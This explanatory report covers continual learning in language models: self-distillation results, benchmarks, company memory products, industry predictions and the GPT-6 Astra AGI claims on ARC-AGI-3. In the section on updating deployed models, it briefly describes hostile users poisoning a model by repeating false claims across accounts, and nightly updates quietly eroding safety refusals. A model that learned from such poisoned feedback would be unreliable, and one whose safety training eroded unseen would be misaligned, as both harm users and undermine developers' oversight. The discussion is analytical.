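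These designs put learning inside the model instead of in a separate training run. The frozen part should be safe from forgetting, but the memory module can still overwrite its older contents. What the model learns lasts beyond a session only if the company saves the module instead of resetting it. If the company saves it, each user or customer needs a separate module, or their memories will mix.

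Continual backpropagation, from Richard Sutton's group, addresses loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains on one task after another can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. The method trains the network in the usual way but also keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values, so the network always has some units that can learn.

Resetting little-used units doesn't by itself protect old abilities, and it could cause forgetting, since a unit that the current task hardly uses may still matter for an old one. Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" therefore needs more support than this method provides. But a model that had to learn for years would need to avoid both forgetting and losing its ability to learn, and most of the other methods were designed only to prevent forgetting.

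### Self-distillation

Given an example in the context window, models can often do tasks they otherwise can't. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this ability to train a model's weights. They run the same model in two ways. The "teacher" sees a question along with an expert's answer, while the "student" sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training then adjusts the student's weights so that its choice of each token becomes more like the teacher's.

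In mathematical terms, training reduces the difference between two probability distributions, π(y | x) for the student and π(y | x, c) for the teacher, where *x* is the question, *y* is the answer and *c* is the expert's example. This works like reinforcement learning with a reward for each token:

reward = log[π(token | x, c) / π(token | x)]

Suppose the manager asks when the third quarter starts. Without her correction in its context, the model gives "July" a 90% chance and "October" 5%. With the correction, it gives "July" 2% and "October" 95%. The reward is about −3.8 for "July" and +2.9 for "October". After enough training, the model should answer "October" without seeing the correction. This resembles the nightly stage Karpathy imagined, in which a model moves the day's lessons from its context into its weights.

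Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model copy an expert's exact words, which also changes its style and other habits. In self-distillation, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, guided by a teacher, which is the same model shown an expert's example. The teacher departs from those answers only where the example makes a difference. On a tool-use task, the teacher got every question right, compared with 42% for the original model, but its answers differed from the original model's only about half as much as a fine-tuned model's did.

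To test the method on new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model hadn't seen in training. They asked it both direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
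| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The results on indirect questions are more interesting because these questions require the model to use what it learned instead of repeating it. But a frozen model did slightly better when given the right article. Self-distillation therefore seems most useful when nobody knows in advance which article the model will need, or when the material is too long to keep looking up.

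With self-distillation, the model also kept earlier skills as it learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine in turn, although some forgetting remained. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the model to lose each skill soon after training moved on to the next. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took roughly four times as long. It also worked poorly for large changes, such as turning a model that answers immediately into one that reasons step by step.

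The biggest difference between these experiments and learning on the job is that the method needs an expert's answer, while users mostly give incomplete comments, some of which are wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that shows the teacher error messages instead of an expert's answer. That method suits programming better than editing videos.

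### Eight methods under one set of rules

Each of these experiments used its own model, data and measure of success, so their scores can't be compared directly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, tries eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, mostly with Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. The methods fall into four groups:

- **Prompts.** GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, tests the new versions and keeps the best. ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons from earlier attempts, adding and removing entries.
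- **Training on given answers.** This group has ordinary fine-tuning and a version of self-distillation.
- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. SDPO trains the model to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones.
- **Compression.** Cartridges turns documents into a compact block that the frozen model can load. In-place TTT adjusts some weights while the model processes an input, then resets them before the next.

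In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA's financial score rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back once it started on biology. So a model can forget even if its weights never change, because new instructions can replace the ones an old task needed. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above where they started, and the compression methods learned little.

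The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to learn the new facts without forgetting others that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved without that kind of loss.

The paper's appendix weakens part of this result. Many of the Wikipedia edits had changed only formatting or wording, so the authors filtered them out. They also gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this revised test, self-distillation no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO did best, but the improvement was small: they scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, against 0.17 for the original model.

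This result may not contradict Shenfeld's 89%, because the experiments were quite different. Shenfeld's model learned about new events, so it had no old answers to replace, and it trained on far more text about each event. In the comparison, each method made only one pass through 500 facts, or about 16 training steps. The comparison also used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards its old answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version of self-distillation after brief training than against the original.

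In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. With GRPO, the model got worse, probably because share prices are noisy and it learned from predictions that were right or wrong by chance. With self-distillation, its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, so the final figure could easily be off by more than ten points.

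The last test was closest to office work. An agent had to complete a chain of steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email, where each step depended on the one before. A larger model with 32 billion weights completed 32.4% of three-step chains on its own and 46.5% with an ACE playbook. The smaller model completed none on its own and 40% after fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts. On ten-step chains, every version scored close to zero.

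The authors conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most situations and that different kinds of change need different methods. The first three tests support this for an 8-billion-weight model, but the Gmail test counts somewhat against it, because notes helped there at every chain length. The measured gain may be too high, though, since the authors had no separate test set for the playbook. A larger model might also write better notes and use them better.

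### How well the best agents learn from notes

*Continual Learning Exam* tests much stronger models, though only with frozen weights. Each task has five levels, and work from the early levels is useful throughout. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later fixes affect the team's chips, then measures one of the bugs, adapts the fixes, prepares the result for a security review and writes a notice for customers.

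The agents can keep notes and learned procedures from one task to the next. In one run, they had one attempt at each level. In another, they got a second attempt after a hint about which kind of requirement they had missed. These are some of the results, as a share of all 600 levels.

| Model and harness | One attempt | Feedback and a second attempt | Tasks finished in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
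| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 12.5% |

Sonnet 5 gained 13 points from feedback and a second attempt, while the median gain across all 17 combinations of model and harness was about five. These gains measure how well an agent can fix its work after a hint, which is useful but different from remembering the lesson for the next task. Measuring lasting learning would require running the same agents again with their notes erased before each task. The authors recommend this comparison but haven't reported one.

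The choice of harness affects scores. With feedback, the six models that ran in both harnesses averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of the difference, but a harness also controls how a model uses tools and checks its work.

Strict grading probably lowers all of these scores. A level has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent has to meet every one, so a single wrong decision by the grader can fail a level and end the task. The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its disagreements were spread at random, it would agree with people on all 27 only about 42% of the time. But disagreements probably cluster in a few difficult levels, and many wouldn't change whether the agent passed.

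### Would these results hold for the largest models?

The experiments that changed language models' weights used models that were probably far smaller than the leading ones. In *CurLL*, for instance, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 135 million weights on material for children aged five to ten. The largest model in Shenfeld's experiments had 14 billion weights.

Forgetting should have the same basic cause in models of any size, but how much a model forgets is much harder to predict. Larger models forgot more in the research that Hou and colleagues review, yet self-distillation worked better as models grew. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but was four points ahead at 7 billion and seven points ahead at 14 billion. This makes sense because the teacher has to interpret the example, and larger models do that better. That is a good reason to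 expect the method to keep working in the largest models, but three sizes are too few to say how well.

The number of updates may matter even more than the size of the model. The experiments taught a model either 1,000 trivia facts or three skills one after another. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 launched. If one in 10,000 of them had given it a lasting correction each week, it would have had to learn 70,000 corrections a week. None of the experiments comes close to testing a year of updates at that rate.

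### Updating a model that people are using

Even if a method works in the laboratory, a company still has to decide whose feedback to trust. Hostile users could repeat a false claim from thousands of accounts until the model learns it. Automatic checks would catch some of this. For example, tests can show that a program is broken no matter how many users praise it. But automatic checks don't work for most advice or writing. GRPO's results on share prices suggest that honest feedback can also do harm if it's noisy enough.

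Companies also have to keep customers' information apart. If one customer's confidential price list went into shared weights, a competitor might be able to get the model to repeat it. Giving each customer a separate LoRA module mostly avoids this, and the company can delete the module when the customer leaves. But then nobody else benefits from what the model learned, which removes much of the advantage that Patel expects from merging lessons across thousands of jobs. Another problem is that replay requires the company to keep the old data.

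Separate modules also need much less storage than separate models. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so full copies for 1,000 customers would need 200 terabytes. If each customer's module had 0.1% as many weights, all 1,000 modules would fit in another 200 gigabytes. The company would still have to pay for training, and self-distillation's extra cost matters more if the company trains every night instead of once every few months. Notes are cheaper to update, but the model has to reread them for every answer that uses them, which makes those answers more expensive.

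Safety testing may be the hardest of these problems. New training can weaken earlier safety training, so a developer would need to test again after each update. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests at release and that rate falls by one-thousandth of its current value every night, it would be down to about 62% after a year. A test with 1,000 requests would almost never detect one night's change, because its margin of error is about two percentage points. The developer would have to compare each version with the original release, not just with the previous night's version, and be ready to undo months of learning if the total loss became too large.

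## The prediction that continual learning would be solved in 2026

Nobody had publicly shown that any of these methods could keep a leading model learning for months. A researcher at Anthropic still predicted that continual learning would be solved in 2026. The company's chief executive thought AI might get most of the way to AGI without it.

### What Amodei, Douglas and Patel predicted

On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), released on 30 July, Kantrowitz read Patel's claim that the lack of continual learning was a "huge, huge problem" to Dario Amodei, who answered that obstacles in AI often look fundamental and then turn out not to be. He said people had thought reasoning was such an obstacle two years earlier, and the solution was to use reinforcement learning and let the model write down its working. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was also "not as difficult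 as it seems", but didn't say what the evidence was. Transformer, which dates the remark to August, quotes it without the "maybe".

Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, made the much more specific prediction that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. According to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), he said this on the podcast No Priors, and some listeners took it as a sign that Anthropic knew something others didn't. The quote doesn't define "satisfying", so it's hard to say what would prove him wrong.

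Patel expected a slower process. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020. Nobody "solved" in-context learning that year, and developers were still improving it five years later. He thought AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. Human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, until roughly the first half of the 2030s.

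In early 2026, Amodei told Patel there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning "in the next year or two". That period runs to early 2028, so he was less confident about 2026 than Douglas was.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that nobody had solved continual learning. He didn't give a separate date for it in that interview, but his definition of AGI includes learning, so his AGI forecasts also imply a latest date for continual learning. That date was 2036 in January and 2029 by October.

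### The argument that weights don't have to change

Amodei argues that AI can transform the economy without continual learning. On the Big Technology Podcast, he imagined a Nobel prize winner in biology who can't read new textbooks or absorb any new information. That would be a serious handicap, but ten million such people would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

He also claimed that existing methods may already provide much of what people want from continual learning. A model's training is so broad that it starts a job knowing more than any new employee, and it can pick up the details of the job from its context window. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read.

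Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large body of code, whereas a model can read it at the start of a session. Amodei said that lack of experience at the user's company is not among the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the work. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding his point, since a model can learn what it needs from its context if the information is there. This is a good reply, but it doesn't apply to jobs where nobody has written the information down.

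Patel also mentioned a study from the year before in which experienced developers worked on code they knew well. They felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. The study fits his view, because these developers had the background that the AI lacked. But the tools have improved a lot since then, and Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous.

Patel's own test was the work of a video editor with six months' experience. Amodei expected an AI to rebuild that experience by watching earlier interviews, studying the history of edits, reading what viewers had written online, and questioning Patel and his staff. He guessed that this was one to three years away, though he called it "more like a 50/50 thing". He said it depended on several things, including more reliable computer use. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65%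 and 70% in 15 months.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further than Amodei. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from more useful work. He thinks that if companies keep scaling their systems, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it" without a special method. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested testing this kind of claim by checking whether models that practised in more training environments also pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, with no further training. If they do, and the effect grows with the number of environments, Lambert is probably right.

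*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the more modest prediction that notes and summaries will become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027" as models get better at using them. It reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always found a way to bring up an irrelevant note, while Claude ignored it. Judging when a memory matters is a skill that developers can train without changing how memory works.

An organisation of agents might also learn even if no single agent does. A reader of Patel's December essay imagined agents that notice they are bad at something customers want, build training environments for it, and update the model. The agents might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it, so the group might still learn faster. The reader admitted that this wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into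 1,000 different wars.

### Patel's answer

In June 2026, Patel set out the case for long context windows and then argued against it. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context window in a KV cache, so the cache grows as the model learns more this way. People, by contrast, forget most of the detail of what they experience and keep the lesson. Patel thinks this compression helps them apply the lesson elsewhere.

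He also worried that even if a model became very good at something during a long session, it would lose that skill at the end unless some of it got back into the weights. Customers show a model what their organisations are like and which mistakes it tends to make, which it can't learn from exercises designed in advance. Patel compared current models to a gifted graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship and keeps being given case studies instead.

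The point about compression is a strong objection to storing everything, but a weaker one to using notes and summaries, which do compress. For those, the question is whether words can capture what was learned. *Why We Need Continual Learning*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that context is enough when the answer, or pieces of it, already exists somewhere, but may not be enough for real discoveries, contests against an opponent, or knowledge that people can't put into words.

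Patel had a further reason for doubt, because Amodei had told him that a model may get worse at long contexts if its developer trained it only on short ones. Patel took this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he added that he might be reading too much into it. He probably was, since a model can have technical trouble reading a text longer than any it trained on, and we can infer little from that about whether its planning or judgement would transfer.

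Patel acknowledged that changing the weights also has a drawback, because it takes far more examples than learning in context. His example was Cursor Tab, a feature of the programming tool Cursor that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and all of them train it to do the same thing. Patel hadn't seen a product that learned different things for different users this way, because one user doesn't produce enough data.

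So he ended up wanting both. He pictures an AI in late 2027 that works with someone for a week and keeps everything in context. If the person gives it a thumbs up, the developer's system distils what it learned into the model's weights. Amodei and Patel therefore agree that context can handle the first few days of a job, but disagree about whether it can handle six months.

### Would six months of work fit?

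Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours (26 weeks of 40 hours). If the work produces 10,000 tokens an hour, close to the pace of continuous conversation, it produces about 10.4 million tokens in total. The largest context windows, at one to two million tokens, would hold 2.5 to 5 weeks of that work, so they would have to be about five to ten times as large to hold all six months.

That isn't a huge increase. Patel noted that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, a factor of 64 in three years. Amodei has said that nothing prevents a window of 100 million words, about as much as a person hears in a lifetime, and that the remaining difficulties are engineering problems.

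But 10,000 tokens an hour may be far too low, because it leaves out everything the worker sees. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. At that rate, six months of a video editor's work would come to about a billion tokens, and the largest existing context windows would hold an hour or two of it. An AI agent that reads whole files can also get through 10,000 tokens in much less than an hour.

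Even the lower figure, 10.4 million tokens, would take 3.3 terabytes of memory at Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token. That is more than 20 times as much as the model's own weights, and every employee's assistant would need its own cache. Newer designs can store less. If one reduced the cache a hundredfold without losing anything important, it would take only about 33 gigabytes. The model would still have to find the right detail among ten million tokens, and Patel said users report that models handle very long contexts less well.

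### What notes would have to keep

The alternative is to shorten the record. If an assistant kept 100,000 tokens of notes on those six months, it would have about 70 words for each hour of work, which is plenty for most hours but far too few for some.

Facts are easier to summarise, but they still need some context. A note that the financial year begins in April should also name the company, and somebody has to update it if the company changes its calendar. Decisions are harder to summarise because the reason matters as much as the result. Patel's trouble with Claude Code came from summaries that recorded a choice but not his reason for it. The notes should also cover what people tried and gave up on, or the assistant will suggest it again.

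Retrieval avoids this loss by keeping the original records and searching them when needed. But a search can miss a record that is worded differently from the request, as with the sales manager's note about April.

The hardest lessons to keep are ones that no single record contains. The manager may never say that her board distrusts forecasts without a range. An assistant could learn this only by noticing that she has corrected a dozen slides the same way. Retrieving one of those corrections wouldn't reveal the pattern, so the system has to look for patterns in advance and write them down. It also has to mark them as guesses, because she might have had a different reason each time.

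### What companies had released by late 2026

OpenAI has built something like this. ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024, but at first it mostly saved one only after a strong cue, such as a user telling it to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and writes notes without being asked. The company calls this "dreaming" and released a much-improved version in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a note that the trip has happened, so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there.

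OpenAI's account describes no change to the model's weights. Patel uses the same word for a different and much more speculative idea, in which a model builds simulations of its work and trains its weights by practising in them. EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games, does something similar. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice after both had played a new game for two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one.

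The notes a system infers about a user can also be wrong. Caswell points out in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that users can easily delete a false fact they once stated, but a false assumption by the system may affect every later answer without their noticing. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary it shows users may not include everything.

Other products keep notes on more of what people do. According to MacStories, OpenAI's Computer History turns a user's actions on a Mac into text files that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can read later. Claude stores information from chats in a separate database, according to Transformer.

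On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that go on working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that a user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what the dot may do on its own. The dots run on GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own computer in the cloud. Since late October some users have been able to text their dot, which has the same memory there as in the app. A dot is closer to an employee than a chatbot is, because it can keep the same work going for weeks. But working continuously is different from learning, and the release notes don't claim that a dot's underlying model improves with experience.

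OpenAI also sells Presence, an agent that talks to a company's customers, and says it is "designed to learn with you". Codex examines conversations that went badly and proposes changes, which the company's staff test against the current version before approving them. The agent improves, but people supervise every step.

A few smaller companies do update weights. In January 2026, Datawizz (2026) announced Continuous Learning, a product for businesses that run their own specialised models. If a support worker edits a reply the model suggested, the edit becomes training data, and a ticket that a customer reopens counts as a failure. The business then trains a new version and tests it before release. Engram, a start-up, wants to put the context of a particular job into a model's weights, as its founders explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

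Large companies have good reasons to prefer notes. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM software architect, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust AI partly because its weights stay the same: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Personal weights could also be very expensive to run. Patel explained in August 2026 that a model is cheap to run only when its hardware answers many requests at once with the same weights. For one DeepSeek model, that means more than 2,400 requests. A person with a private copy might use the hardware over 100 times less efficiently. Small LoRA modules would avoid most of this cost if they can hold enough of what the model learns.

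### Was Douglas right?

Whether the prediction came true depends on what "solved" means. If it means that models' weights change as people use them, Cursor Tab qualifies and Datawizz's product comes close. But Cursor Tab learns one narrow skill from all its users, and Datawizz's customers retrain their models only from time to time. OpenAI doesn't mention its main models' weights changing this way in its descriptions of its memory system and dots, and in August 2026 Patel still wrote about continual learning as something in the future. A few narrow products that work are progress, but not a satisfying solution to the general problem.

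A much easier standard is remembering things from one session to the next, which ChatGPT, Claude and the dots all do. But ChatGPT had been doing this since 2024, so Douglas almost certainly meant more than that. By this standard, he could claim at most that memory got noticeably better in 2026, which seems true.

The standard that matters most for AGI is whether a system gets better at a job over several months, as a person does. There is no good public evidence that any system does. The best agents still failed more than half of the levels in *Continual Learning Exam* even with notes and feedback, and in November Patel said GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. Neither is a direct test, which would follow an agent through months of the same job. The dots are too new for that, since one that started work on launch day won't have six months' experience until the end of March 2027.

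So Douglas's prediction was probably wrong in any sense that would have been news when he made it. He said "solved" and not "released", so he could still be right if Anthropic or another company has solved the problem privately. But a company with a working method would have strong commercial reasons to sell it, even if it wanted to test it for safety first.

Patel's forecast for 2026 was more accurate. Companies released products that count as progress, though the big ones mostly called them "memory", and the product named Continuous Learning came from a start-up. His estimate of five to ten more years is still untested, and he has probably shortened it, since he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Amodei's "next year or two" runs until early 2028. Amodei's claim that AI could advance a long way without continual learning looks stronger than it did in 2025,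 because models have learned to complete much longer programming tasks with their weights frozen.

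## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of that weekend, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its most important chip supplier had said that AGI was here. Brockman pointed to how well Astra uses a computer and to its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Neither claim rested on learning after deployment, the ability Altman had said was missing in GPT-5.

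### Who claimed what

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". A few minutes earlier, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he had said people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and had left users to decide whether it qualified. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in an interview quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that he didn't specify a definition or a test.

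He had come closer to defining AGI earlier in the year, when he said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing it existed. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as expecting an AI with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said it no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Using the word therefore had far fewer consequences for OpenAI than in 2025. Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

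On the podcast Sources, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Yet in August he had said on another podcast that we are now practically in the singularity, an even vaguer and more dramatic term (HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*).

OpenAI was more careful in writing. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but never as AGI. In *AI is now superior to humans*, Goldstuck noticed the omission and joked that if OpenAI believed it had AGI, it should have let Astra give the briefing.

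Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI and noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) also reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

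Huang has used the term in several ways. In 2023 he meant software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI that builds a billion-dollar company that soon fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call in August he called AGI a senseless milestone. His September post didn't define AGI, so nobody can check his claim, though his financial interest doesn't make it wrong.

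### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best evidence for Brockman's view comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs. A player gets a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to try things, work out what each action does, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games need only very basic knowledge, so a model can't get far by recalling facts.

Players score higher if they use fewer actions. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions on each level among those who finished it. A system that solves a level by trying everything needs far more actions and scores lower. The benchmark therefore tests sample efficiency, which the ten-ability definition of AGI leaves out.

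ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is easy to misread as an average score. OpenAI estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

OpenAI made that estimate in July while investigating why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

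OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to replace deletion with compaction, which summarises the older part of a long session. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in two ways and reported both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

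| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's weights were the same in both columns, so the gap must come from what information the model could keep from one move to the next. With notes alone, it was roughly in the position of Patel's saxophone students. Losing information between moves also made it slower. On the games it solved both ways, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

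The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the first row. With reasoning switched off, Astra in the adapter still beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. There should be little hidden reasoning to keep at that setting, so the benefit may come mainly from better handling of the session's history. The title overstates the harness's role, though. Sol had similar help from OpenAI's harness in July but scored 38.3%, on a different set of games, so most of the rise to 99.9% probably comes from the model.

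OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness is fairer. OpenAI argues that keeping the reasoning matches how people use its models. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and it wants the same conditions for every company. The adapter seems better for judging what Astra can do, and the Standard harness for ranking it against other models. Scores from the two shouldn't be compared with each other, but OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, and many news stories repeated the comparison. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two models released within months of each other.

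Some researchers also suspected OpenAI of retesting the model to get higher scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% and the live page 99.9%, and that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy at Stanford attributed changes like this to repeated testing under slightly different conditions. A simpler explanation here is that the two scores come from different levels of effort, since the table lists both. OpenAI says it reports the best result at any level. This makes the model look slightly better, but here it adds only about a point. It is harder to explain why OpenAI changed a hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back.

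### What Astra did in the games

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize's staff had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need much more exploring than people do.

Astra's notes help explain how it managed. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, with one line to record the lengths of some moving parts and another to list its planned changes in order. In a separate test where it could also write code, it built a program to navigate a maze and extended it as it found out more, adding rules for combat when guards appeared and then a model of moving patrols.

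This counts against Sutskever's view that models generalise dramatically worse than people, at least in small games. Patel later suggested a similar measure of progress, based on how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. But the score counts only actions, so it doesn't penalise a model for thinking for a very long time before each move. The games are also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one try can establish a rule. At work, a proposal may fail because it was bad or because the client was in a bad mood, and an employee needs many more tries to tell which.

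Neither score measures learning over months. In the Standard harness, Astra's notes last for one game. The adapter keeps more, but for the same purpose, and nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that the weights change in either setup. ARC Prize doesn't report whether playing 99 games made Astra better at the hundredth. The adapter makes the assistant more likely to remember the sales manager's correction about her company's financial year an hour later, but the score with the adapter doesn't show that the assistant will remember it in a new session on Friday.

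ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It said it had warned from the start that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. One reason it gave was that the games have closed rules and fixed goals.

### Marcus and the ten tasks

Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester. He judged Astra by a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe four of the tasks as things ordinary adults can do, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most capable people can do. Following the order of their list, these are:

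| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most capable people | Write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality discovery; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

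Brundage wins if a panel of judges finds that AI could do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The AI can't be a completely separate system for each task, but it can be tailored using up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

In his first reaction to Astra, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He also complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts early access but not sceptics. By 6 September he thought Astra might meet one or two of them, according to Diario TI, which doesn't name them.

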